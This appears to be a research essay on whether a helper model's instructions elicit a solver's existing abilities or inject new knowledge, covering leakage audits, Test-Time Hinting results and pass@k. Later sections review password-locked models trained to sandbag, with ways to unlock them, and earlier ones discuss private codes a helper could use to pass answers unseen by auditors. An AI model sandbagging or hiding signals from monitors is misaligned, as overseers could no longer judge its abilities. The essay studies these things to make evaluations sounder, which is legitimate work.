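Another way to limit the information is to train very few of a model's weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share of the gap recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several tasks, model sizes and model families.

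If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about twice the capacity of the 50-token instruction. That is too little to store a substantial new skill, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. The 95% result is less conclusive because 10,000 parameters can hold 160,000 bits, enough for many facts and shortcuts, although the model may have used only a small part of that capacity.

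*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports results with even fewer trained parameters. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 94.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with 13 trained parameters and nearly 82% with one. A Llama model needed 500 to reach 85% and barely improved on its starting score with fewer than five. So the number of bits needed depends heavily on the model as well as the task. Qwen may have seen more text resembling these problems in pretraining, in which case the new parameters had less to add.

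A small number of examples can contain a lot of information. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. This suggests, as the paper argues, that the training activated something only the large model had. But 29 long solutions can easily contain tens of thousands of tokens, far more information than 13 parameters can hold. The smaller models' poor results after training on the same text are therefore stronger evidence for elicitation than the small number of examples.

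### What carries over to written instructions

A small set of trained weights is more like a fixed instruction than a per-item one, because it stays the same for every item. If a few hundred bits of weights can elicit a skill, a paragraph of text might too, and neither can hold the answers to thousands of new questions. These results make it plausible that a helper could elicit a great deal with a short fixed instruction, but they don't support the same conclusion for per-item instructions.

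EDL can't be applied directly, because it depends on a series of labels and on a model that changes after each one, whereas a solver reads an instruction once without changing its weights. The thresholds in bits per trainable parameter have no equivalent either. The helper does change during training, but it learns by reinforcement, and Donoway and colleagues developed EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct labels.

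EDL could still provide useful background on the solver. An experimenter could fine-tune a copy of it on a few labelled examples, without the helper. If the copy reaches the helper-assisted score after absorbing very few bits, the solver was probably close to having the ability, and elicitation becomes a credible explanation for the helper's gain. If reaching that score takes a large EDL, the copy probably had more to learn. Both results describe only the solver, so the experimenter would still have to check what the instructions contained.

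The solver's own predictions also give a tighter count of the bits in an instruction than vocabulary size does. If the solver, when asked to write an instruction for the item, would produce the helper's text with probability 2⁻ᵏ, the text carries k bits for that solver. The solver would write a 10-bit instruction about once in 1,024 attempts, so the helper's contribution was to select it. This gives a rough way to distinguish a strategy that a solver rarely finds from one that it never finds. However, much of k may come from the wording rather than the content, and an instruction with a low k may still state the answer. A solver that already gives 28 a probability of 0.20 needs only 2.3 bits to learn that 28 is correct.

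### Training without outside labels

The limiting case is a model that improves with no labels from anyone else. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), fine-tuned pretrained models on labels that the models had generated themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set D the score

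U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log-probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two solutions to the same problem as correct when their final answers differ. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

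The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It resolves any contradictions and keeps a change that raises the score. It occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a poor early choice. The model then trains on the finished labels.

This method did as well as training on the true labels when the task was to judge whether answers to factual questions were true or whether mathematical solutions were correct. It beat training on labels from human annotators when the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. The researchers also had models predict which of two blog posts a man had written, a task the models did much better than people. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as with true labels, while the human annotators averaged 60%.

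They then trained a reward model for an assistant in the same way. It scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. In comparisons judged by another of Anthropic's reward models, an assistant trained with it beat one trained with the human-supervised reward model 60% of the time. The method received no outside answers, so the gains can't have come from them. It did receive a description of each task and the rules about contradictions, so it had a little outside information.

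Training the solver on its own labels could serve as another control in helper experiments, alongside giving it instructions it wrote itself. This control is easiest for tasks like these, where the model chooses between two labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, notes that the method also works poorly on long inputs, because many labelled examples have to fit in the prompt.

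The method fails when a concept isn't "salient" to the model, meaning the model wouldn't naturally apply it to the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", counted that one as better, and asked the model which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing. It could surely find the word, but its concept of a good poem gave it no reason to prefer poems containing it.

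### Why few bits don't prove elicitation

A helper could raise the solver's accuracy on the poem task from 50% to nearly 100% with one sentence, "Prefer the poem that mentions the sun," which is about 70 bits at 10 bits per word. The solver had no way of knowing this preference, so the gain is injection by the working definition, even though the instruction's small size and large effect make it look like the most efficient elicitation.

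Donoway and colleagues' framework would probably classify it differently, because the model could already apply the rule and needed only to learn which rule to use. That makes sense when assessing a dangerous capability, since anyone who guessed the rule could unlock the capability, but less sense when asking whether the helper knew something the solver didn't. A preference, a file format or a company's private policy can be very short and still be what the solver lacked.

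When the helper writes a separate instruction for each item, the decisive fact can be even shorter. If a tax calculation depends on whether a benefit counts as income, the word "taxable" settles the question. That word carries one bit if the solver thought both possibilities equally likely, and the solver still has to do all the arithmetic. An experimenter who looked only at the length of the instruction, or at how much work the solver did after reading it, would miss that the helper supplied the decisive fact.

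A short instruction can also work without supplying new knowledge. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, researchers trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so the password elicits abilities the models are known to have.

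## Checking whether the instructions give away the answer

Even a very short instruction may give away the answer, because a few bits are enough to do so. To find leaks, experimenters can search the instructions for the answer, have people or a model read them, train a separate model to guess the answer from them, or paraphrase them and measure how much of the solver's gain remains. The later checks can catch subtler leaks, but each can still miss some.

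### Searching and reading

The simplest check is to search the instructions for the correct answer. This misses reworded answers, such as "twice fourteen" for 28. It also raises a false alarm if the same text appears for another reason, such as a step in a calculation.

On a multiple-choice test, good advice may name several options, so experimenters have to count how often the correct one is among them. If each instruction names two of the four options, chosen without regard to the answer, this will happen about half the time. A much higher share means that the instructions narrow down the answer.

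Readers can recognise a leak however it is worded, even if it only implies the answer. But a reader who already knows the answer may look for the answer itself and overlook a sentence that rules out the other options. It is safer to show the reader only the instructions and the options, and ask for a guess. If these guesses are right clearly more often than guesses from the options alone, the instructions leak the answer.

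Reading instructions by hand is slow, so samples are usually small. If readers find no leaks in n randomly chosen instructions, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. Readers are also unlikely to notice a private code, such as a first word that signals the correct option. A model can read every instruction, but it may miss such codes too.

### Answer-recovery probes

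An answer-recovery probe automates the blind guess. Experimenters train a separate model to predict the correct answer from the instruction and the options, then test it on new items. They train a second probe on the options alone, because the options may contain clues. If the first probe does better than the second, the instructions carry information about the answer. Unlike a human reader, a probe can learn a private code if the code is regular enough to show up in its training data.

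A probe may find nothing because there is no leak or because it is too weak to detect one. Experimenters can tell these apart by adding the answer to a known share of the instructions, in plain and in reworded form, and checking that the probe's accuracy rises as much as it should.

Leaks are also harder to detect on multiple-choice tests. If a share L of the instructions give away the answer and a perfect probe guesses on the rest, its accuracy on four-option questions is

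L + (1 − L)/4.

On four-option multiple-choice questions, a probe that can't solve the problems gets about 25% right by guessing, and leakage on 6% of items raises its accuracy to only 29.5%. If the answers are large whole numbers, the probe will almost never guess correctly, so the same leakage would raise its accuracy from about 0% to 6%, which is much easier to detect.

Showing the probe the question too would let it catch more leaks, but its success would be harder to interpret. A probe that can attempt the question may do better just because the instruction contains good advice. Experimenters therefore tend to prefer a weak probe. If it succeeds, that is good evidence of a leak, though failure is only modest evidence that there is none.

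### Explanations that repeat the answer

Researchers developed probes like these to evaluate explanations, which often contain the answer they are meant to explain. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a "simulator" to predict another model's output from the input, the explanation or both. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. They then measure how much adding the explanation to the input improves the simulator's accuracy, separately for the two kinds of explanation, and take the plain average:

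LAS = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but the LAS score is only 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight. Leaking explanations can be this common in practice. Estimates made with the simulator suggest that about 85% of human-written explanations leaked on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

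Three of the researchers checked the simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. They could predict the output from the explanation alone in 428 cases, and the simulator had missed 87 of these, or 20%. In a separate test, crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations from which the simulator could recover the answer, so asking people whether an instruction is helpful is a poor way to check for leaks.

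Hase and colleagues also used the probe as a penalty in training. They rewarded a model when its output was predictable from the input and explanation together, and penalised it when the output was predictable from the explanation alone. In one case, this reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%.

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a score for how much an explanation adds beyond the answer itself. The method combines the question and answer into a "vacuous" sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model predicts the answer from this sentence, and another predicts it from the sentence and the explanation together. The score is the second model's log-probability for the answer minus the first's. This is a form of usable information in which the reader already has both the question and the answer. An explanation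 should score about zero if it only repeats the answer, and above zero if it adds a relevant reason.

The weakness is that the vacuous sentence already contains the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that if the first model simply reads it off, even a good explanation has no room to improve the prediction. Their own method tries to make the scoring model ignore the leak:

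- A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to reason, it relies mostly on words that give the answer away, and the researchers identify those words.
- A second model rewrites those words several times, as if each possible answer were the correct one.
- The scoring model then trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on the words that changed.

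The RORA score is the gain in log-probability that this model gets from the explanation. To test it, Jiang and colleagues planted leaks in explanations for true-or-false questions. The scales differ, so the comparison is between the rows of each column:

| Explanation | RORA | Same score without leak protection | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
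| The same facts and the stated answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | Undefined |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Stated answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | Undefined |

Only RORA gave similar scores to the facts with and without the stated answer, and it scored both well above the explanations that contained no facts. LAS is undefined in two rows because the simulator classed every explanation as leaking, which left no non-leaking explanations to average. On a set of multiple-choice questions, RORA was less effective at discounting reworded leaks. It gave the stated answer 0.025 but the restated question and answer 0.325, a quarter of the 1.30 it gave a human-written explanation.

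These methods distinguish an explanation that adds information from one that repeats the answer. This differs from distinguishing elicitation from injection, because the new information that improves an explanation may, in a helper's instruction, be knowledge the solver lacked. An instruction that supplies an unfamiliar fact could score well on both REV and RORA.

LAS is the easiest to adapt. Experimenters can limit their measurement of the solver's gain to items where a probe can't recover the answer from the instruction. A gain on those items is unlikely to come from answers stated in the instruction, although it may still come from injected facts.

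### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing is the best check for codes that depend on wording. Chen and colleagues used it for a related problem. In one of their datasets, most explanations followed a fixed pattern for each label, such as "A implies B", which reveals the label without giving a reason. Their vacuous sentences for that dataset were also first written from templates, so they had a model paraphrase them to keep the scoring models from learning those templates.

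If the first word of a helper's instructions encodes the correct option, a paraphraser without access to the code will usually remove the signal. The solver's gain and the probe's accuracy should then both fall. If only the solver's gain falls, the paraphraser may have removed useful detail instead.

Paraphrasing the instructions doesn't remove an answer that is stated plainly or encoded in their content. For example, a helper might always mention the correct option first. Experimenters can break that code by shuffling the order of the options, but they have to anticipate the code beforehand.

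### Test-Time Hinting

Hou and colleagues applied several of these checks to the hints in *Test-Time Hinting*. Their main test was A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) designed its questions to require common sense and knowledge of the world as well as the picture. The experiment used 17,056 questions for training and 1,145 for testing, each with four options. The solvers were Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano.

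Hou and colleagues argue that writing a useful hint can be easier than answering the question, because solvers repeat the same kinds of mistakes. They had GPT-5 sort the solvers' errors into 12 categories, such as counting, spatial relations and missing knowledge. When two solvers both failed a question, their errors fell into the same category 71% to 76% of the time. A helper could therefore learn to warn about a likely mistake without knowing the answer. But agreement would also be high if a few categories covered most errors, and the researchers don't say how much agreement to expect by chance.

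For each solver, the training set uses only questions that the solver got right in all three attempts or wrong in all three. A GPT-5 "proposer" that could see the correct answer wrote hints, a GPT-5 "editor" removed direct leaks of the answer, and the solver tried the question again. If the solver had already answered correctly, the hint was meant to keep its answer correct.

The helper, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, first learned to imitate the successful hints. It received only the picture, the question with its options, and the solver's name. It then trained for 300 steps of GRPO, writing eight hints per question and receiving the average reward across the three solvers. Half of the questions in this stage were ones that all three solvers could already answer, which gave the helper practice at not turning correct answers into wrong ones.

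These are the results on the test questions. The last column shows the repair rate when the solver received no hint but a request to think step by step:

| Solver | Alone | With hints | Repair rate | Harm rate | Repair rate, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.3% | 84.3% | 49.4% | 6.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.4% | 88.1% | 45.8% | 4.0% | 18.4% |

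For Claude, the hints corrected 123 of 249 mistakes and made 54 of 896 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 69 correct answers. The corrections cover 10.7% of the test questions. But the step-by-step prompt, which contains no knowledge about the picture, also corrected about 65 mistakes, or 5.7% of the questions. The difference in corrections is therefore only about 5% of all questions.

The researchers also compared the hints with having a more capable model criticise the solver's first answer. The criticism required a call to the stronger model and a second attempt by the solver. The hints did better for Claude and Gemini. For GPT-5 Nano, criticism from GPT-5 Mini scored slightly higher, at 89.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

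### Which part of the hint helped

Hou and colleagues tried several simpler hints. One was a fixed checklist of all 12 error categories. Another named the correct category of the solver's mistake, which GPT-5 had assigned after seeing both the right answer and the solver's wrong one. The solver received this category only on questions it had failed, and a step-by-step prompt on the others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the solver alone:

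| Hint | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | −2.6 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| Correct error category | −2.1 | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Untrained helper | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| Helper trained by imitation only | +4.6 | +6.9 | +2.7 |
| Fully trained helper | +6.0 | +7.7 | +3.8 |

Telling the solver what kind of mistake to avoid was not enough, even when the category was correct. This counts against the simplest account of elicitation, in which the solver only needs a general warning. The trained helper's advantage seems to come from what it writes about the particular picture and question, which could also contain injected knowledge.

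The untrained helper had only a small effect, so training mattered, but this comparison doesn't show what the helper learned. Most of the gain came from imitating hints whose author had seen the answer. Reinforcement learning then added 0.8 to 1.4 points. The harm rate improved most consistently, falling from 8.0% to 6.0% for Claude.

The helper also improved solvers it had not trained with. On the same test questions, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 87.6% for Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and from 83.8% to 85.0% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Three larger models from the training families, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, started at 90% to 92% and gained less than a percentage point each. The hints corrected 28% to 38% of these models' mistakes, a much higher share than the other methods did, but the models made few mistakes, and the hints made 2% to 3% of their correct answers wrong.

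On three other sets of questions about pictures, the original solvers gained 3.3 to 11.5 points without retraining of the helper. All nine gains were statistically significant. The largest was for Gemini on RealWorldQA, which consists mostly of photos taken from vehicles.

Across all 17 combinations of solver and test, the gain shrank by about 1.9 points for every 10-point rise in unaided accuracy. Hou and colleagues attribute this to there being fewer mistakes to correct, since the repair rate did not fall. A helper that stated its answers could produce a similar pattern, because its gain would depend on f(p − s), which shrinks as the solver's unaided accuracy s rises.

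### The leakage audit

The first of the audit's three parts was the GPT-5 editor's screening of the training hints. The editor revised 8.4% of the first proposals, and 2.6% of all proposed hints were dropped because they still broke its rules at the end. The editor also enforced rules about the hint's format, tone and reasoning, so these percentages aren't leak rates. They also cover only the proposer's hints, not the ones the trained helper wrote for the test.

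For the second part, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen test hints alongside their questions and answer options. They found none that revealed or implied the correct answer.

The third part used text-only probes, which received the options with or without the helper's hint but neither the picture nor the question. All three probes were based on MiniLM, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers. In two of them, MiniLM stayed unchanged and only a classifier on top of it was trained. In the third, the researchers trained MiniLM as well. The table gives each probe's accuracy with its 95% confidence interval:

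| Probe | Options only | With hints for Claude | With hints for Gemini | With hints for GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged MiniLM, linear classifier | 24.6% (22.0–27.1) | 22.4% (20.0–24.8) | 23.7% (21.2–26.1) | 26.1% (23.6–28.7) |
| Unchanged MiniLM, small neural network | 25.7% (23.3–28.1) | 23.6% (20.9–26.3) | 23.4% (20.9–26.0) | 23.5% (21.0–26.1) |
| Fully trained MiniLM | 27.4% (24.6–30.2) | 28.6% (22.1–37.8) | 23.9% (21.5–26.2) | 30.5% (22.9–37.3) |

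Adding the hints never improved accuracy significantly over the options alone or over the 25% expected from guessing. Hou and colleagues report no evidence of leakage, but note that the audit gives no formal guarantee.

### How much leakage could have gone unnoticed

With no leaks found in 100 hints, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Claude's net gain was only 6% of the test, so if all of the leaks fell on questions Claude would otherwise have failed, they could account for about half of that gain. If the readers also miss half of the leaks they see, the true rate could be as high as 6%, enough to account for the entire gain.

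A random sample is inefficient here because most hints change nothing. Only about 11 of the 100 sampled hints would have repaired one of Claude's mistakes. Reading all 123 hints that repaired a mistake would have taken little more work and checked every repair directly.

There is some reason to expect leaks at about this rate. Before training, the helper's hints clearly favoured one option on 72 of the 1,145 test questions (6.3%), despite an instruction in its prompt not to reveal an answer. The option was the helper's own guess and not always correct. Hou and colleagues don't report the same count for the trained helper.

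Small leak rates are also hard to detect with the probes. Leakage on 6% of items would raise a perfect probe's score to 29.5%, which is well inside the fully trained probe's interval for Claude and also inside its interval for GPT-5 Nano. For GPT-5 Nano, this probe scored 3.1 points higher with the hints than without them. That difference could easily be chance, but if it were real, it would correspond to complete leakage on about 4% of questions, slightly more than the solver's net gain of 3.8 points.

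The other two probes have narrower intervals, and for Claude both intervals exclude 29.5%. This would be good evidence against leakage on 6% of items if we knew that these probes could detect a leak. They apparently compress the options and the hint into a single list of 384 numbers, from which the classifier has to identify the option the hint favours. That may be too difficult even when the hint states the answer outright. Hou and colleagues don't report a test with planted leaks, so we can't tell.

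Even a perfect probe would need leakage on about 5% of the 1,145 questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Testing it only on repaired questions would be much more sensitive. If leaks on 6% of all questions had produced Claude's net gain, they would account for 69 of the 123 repairs, and a perfect probe would answer about 67% of the 123 repaired questions correctly. The probe would still need to be compared with one that sees only the options, since repaired questions may have unusual options.

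### Facts about the picture

The probes could not detect facts that matter only to someone looking at the picture. Suppose the question asks how many people are in a photograph, with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5. The solver has counted three, and the hint is "Include the person behind the car." The hint almost gives the solver the answer 4, but it doesn't help a probe without the picture predict the total. The readers had the question and options, but they were checking the hints for answers, so they might reasonably have passed this one too.

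One of the paper's examples is close to this. The question is who three people in a red vehicle are, and the options are visitors, customers, firefighters and passengers. Claude first answered "firefighters" because the fire department's name was on the vehicle. The hint contrasted firefighters with visitors and included a question about whether the people wore uniforms or "just casual summer clothes and sunglasses", followed by the instruction "Focus on the people, not the truck branding." Claude then mentioned the casual clothing and sunglasses and correctly answered "visitors".

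The hint doesn't state the answer, but someone who had never seen the picture could probably use it to rule out firefighters. It also drew Claude's attention to the clothing, which Claude had not mentioned before. This is elicitation if Claude could have made out the clothing by itself, because the hint then only redirected its attention. Otherwise, the helper supplied a fact that Claude lacked. Asking Claude separately what the people were wearing would help settle this.

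In all three repairs that the paper illustrates, the hint contrasts the correct answer with the solver's original wrong one. Three selected examples can't show how common this is, but it matters because the solver has information that a text-only probe lacks. If the solver is already inclined to answer "firefighters", the contrast suggests "visitors" as the alternative. Counting how often the contrasts include the correct option would be an easy further check, but it would have to allow for rewording, since one of the three hints uses "waiting to cross" where the option is "awaiting greenlight".

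The harmful hints also suggest that the helper passes on claims about the picture. Hou and colleagues examined 40 cases in which a hint turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Most often, the hint directed the solver to something prominent but irrelevant. In some cases, it mentioned details that the researchers could not verify, and the solver looked for evidence that wasn't there. Presumably the helper can supply true details as well as false ones.

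### The missing helper score

Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the questions the helper can answer by itself. Without that figure, or an item-by-item comparison, we don't know how much of the gain the helper's own answers could explain. We can't infer this from its size (4 billion parameters), because the solvers are also among the smaller and cheaper models in their families.

Another small model's score suggests that the helper may not be much weaker than the solvers. *InternVL3* (2025) reports 70.8% on RealWorldQA for an open model with 8 billion parameters. On the 628 of 765 RealWorldQA questions that Hou and colleagues used, the three solvers scored 62.7%, 65.1% and 70.1% on their own. The comparison is rough because this model is not the helper and the sets of questions differ.

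If the helper could also answer 70.8% of these questions, and Gemini adopted right and wrong answers equally often, stating every answer would raise Gemini's score by at most 5.7 points. That is about half of the actual gain of 11.5 points. Stated answers could explain more of the gain if the helper gave them selectively or Gemini rejected wrong ones.

The experiment makes some kinds of injection unlikely as the main source of the gains. Memorised answers can't explain the improvement on new questions, and a code that only one solver understood would not have helped Grok or Nova Pro. Plainly stated answers can't be common, or the readers would have found some. But the audit doesn't rule out answers on a few percent of questions, hints that narrow the options, or facts about the picture or the world that the solver lacked. Of these, the facts are the most plausible source of a large gain,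 because a helper that sees the same picture could often supply them without breaking the rule against revealing the answer.

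## Testing strong models that have or lack the ability

The checks so far examine the helper and its instructions. But the same fact can be a reminder to one solver and new knowledge to another, so experimenters also need to test the same helper with different solvers. Elicitation can help only a solver that already has the ability, while injection can help one that lacks it. The benefit of injection should shrink as the solver learns the material.

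Suppose two solvers each answer 20% of a test correctly. One has a hidden ability that would raise its score to 60%, while the other can't get past 20% by itself. If a helper's instructions raise the able solver to 50% and the other to 28%, the other solver's 8-point gain must come from something the helper supplied. The able solver gained 22 points more than that, and much of the difference is probably elicitation. Some of it may still be injection, because an able solver can do more with a new fact. If both solvers had risen to 50%, the obvious explanation would be that the helper stated the answers.

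A gain that merely shrinks as solvers get stronger is harder to interpret. Injected knowledge would produce this pattern, but so could elicitation, if stronger solvers already use nearly all of their ability. Solvers that score near the maximum also have little room to improve, whatever the source of the help.

### An ability hidden behind a password

To check that an experiment can detect elicitation, researchers need a solver that is known to have an ability but not show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such solvers in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The password contains no information about how to solve a problem, so the score with the password measures what the locked model can do, and the score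 without it is what an evaluator would see.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming problems, competition mathematics, explanations of mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the locked models on demonstrations, which are problems with good answers. On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. They suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. On explanations of code mistakes, the score rose quickly but stayed well below the score with the password, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely.

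The study also trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often answered wrongly. This is the part of the study most like a weak model instructing a stronger one. The locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B but remained less accurate than they were with the password, even with more demonstrations. A locked model that only copied Llama 7B would have matched its score, so the extra accuracy probably came from the locked model's own ability. However, demonstrations from the very weak model that the locked models already imitated also raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the gain may therefore come from further training weakening the lock, whatever the demonstrations contain.

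Reinforcement learning needed no demonstrations, only a check on whether each answer was correct. It restored most of the ability on the two code tasks, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password. In mathematics, a model locked to imitate the 1-billion-parameter Pythia almost never succeeded, so training had few correct answers to reinforce and worked poorly.

A helper can only write text for its solver, not fine-tune it. In 2024 tests, solved examples in the prompt didn't raise the locked models' accuracy, and neither did simple tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Only prompts containing something very close to the password worked. The researchers had trained the MMLU model to resist solved examples, but they found the same resistance in a mathematics model without that training.

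### Later tests of the locks

Researchers have since repeated the design on larger models and with other methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found that fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every one. Demonstrations from tasks the lock didn't affect did not work, and prompting was unreliable. The single demonstration also improved some models that had no lock. A rise in performance after light training therefore doesn't show that somebody hid the ability, although an ordinary solver with unused ability is the case that matters for a helper experiment.

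*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking on two locked Mistral models. Five solved examples in the prompt recovered much of the hidden ability, while fine-tuning recovered far less. Whether text can open a lock therefore depends on how the lock was built, so experimenters should measure how much ability ordinary prompts recover in their own locked solver before crediting a helper with unlocking it.

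In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) give the most direct evidence that the ability stays in the locked model. They compared the model's internal activity with and without the password on about 40 pairs of prompts, and took the average difference within a layer as a direction. At up to five layers, they then changed only the activity along that direction, setting it to its usual value with the password. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while an edit along a random direction did not. On a Gemma model that other researchers had locked, it recovered only 44%.

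The same experiments also show a limit of using these models to stand in for ordinary solvers. When Le and colleagues gradually moved one model's activity from its locked value to its unlocked value, accuracy stayed low for about half the distance and then rose steeply, so the lock works much like a switch. An ordinary solver that rushes or forgets a theorem probably has no single switch for a helper to find. But nobody trained that solver to ignore advice, so a helper that can't open a lock might still elicit the solver's ability.

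Unlocking the ability doesn't require exactly the right password, either. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes copying a model's internal record of a password into a run without one. Records of wrong passwords in the same format restored the ability just as fully as the right one, and removing the marks around the password lowered recovery to between 60% and 70%. A helper rewarded for the solver's success could stumble on a string with the same effect. The gain would be genuine elicitation, because the string contains nothing about the problem, but it wouldn't be evidence that the helper can give good advice. Experimenters who test helpers on locked solvers should therefore search the helpers' instructions for strings that resemble the password.

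With these precautions, a locked solver makes a good comparison with the weak model it imitates. The two have similar unaided scores, but only the locked solver has the ability. If the same instructions help the locked solver much more than they help the weak model, its hidden ability probably accounts for the difference.

### Repeated attempts as evidence of ability

An ordinary solver has no password, so experimenters have to look for unused ability in other ways. The simplest is to let the solver try each problem many times without help. If it sometimes succeeds, it has the ability in some form, and pass@k measures how easily that ability appears.

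*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that computing 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ from the observed success rate p gives too low a value on average. The estimator described earlier avoids this bias by calculating the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt.

Suppose a solver gets the divisibility problem right in 2 of 200 unaided attempts. The chance that a random 100 of those attempts include neither correct one is (100/200) × (99/199) = 0.249, so pass@100 is about 75%. The simpler formula, which uses the 1% success rate directly, gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Either score suggests an ability that a helper could elicit.

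But the solver may only have guessed. The answer to this problem must be a whole number from 0 to 100. A solver picking at random from those 101 numbers would be right about twice in 200 attempts, and its true pass@100 would be 63%. Two successes in 200 are therefore almost no evidence that it can solve the problem. A high pass@k is even weaker evidence on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

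Experimenters can read the successful attempts and count only those with a sound derivation. They can also compare how often the solver gives the right answer with how often it gives each plausible wrong one. Programming tasks avoid most of the problem, because a solver is unlikely to guess a working program. However, *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that pass@k on such tasks depends heavily on the quality of the tests. A wrong program may pass weak tests.

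A low pass@k is also inconclusive. A solver that fails all 200 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 1.5%, by the 3/n rule. More seriously, it may have an ability that it never uses. The locked mathematics model had the ability but almost never succeeded without its password. Light fine-tuning, including training the solver on its own labels, can reveal some abilities that don't show up in repeated attempts.

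In a helper experiment, pass@k is most useful for sorting the solver's failures. Suppose a solver usually fails 50 items, but given 200 attempts at each, it solves 30 of them at least once and the other 20 never. If the helper's instructions fix 18 of the 30 and only 1 of the 20, most of the gain is on items the solver could already sometimes solve. If they fix just as large a share of the 20, the helper is probably supplying knowledge the solver lacks. But a helper that knows only the easier answers would also do better on the 30, so it still matters which items the helper can answer itself.

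### A language the solver has hardly seen

The opposite control requires a task that depends on knowledge the solver can't have. Translating Kalamang, as in Asawa and colleagues' experiment, comes close. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the language as having virtually no web presence, so a model could have learned little of it from ordinary training text.

The benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, asks models to translate short texts between Kalamang and English. It supplies a linguistics book on Kalamang grammar, a bilingual word list, and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Its usual score, chrF, measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that read the book translate far better than models that don't. This is clearly a case of injected knowledge, though it is less clear which part of the book the models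 use.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested this by dividing the book in two. One part contained its example sentences and word pairs with their translations, less than a fifth of the text. The other contained the grammatical explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book or one of the parts, and scored 100 translations in each direction with chrF++, a version of the measure that also takes word order into account:

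| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

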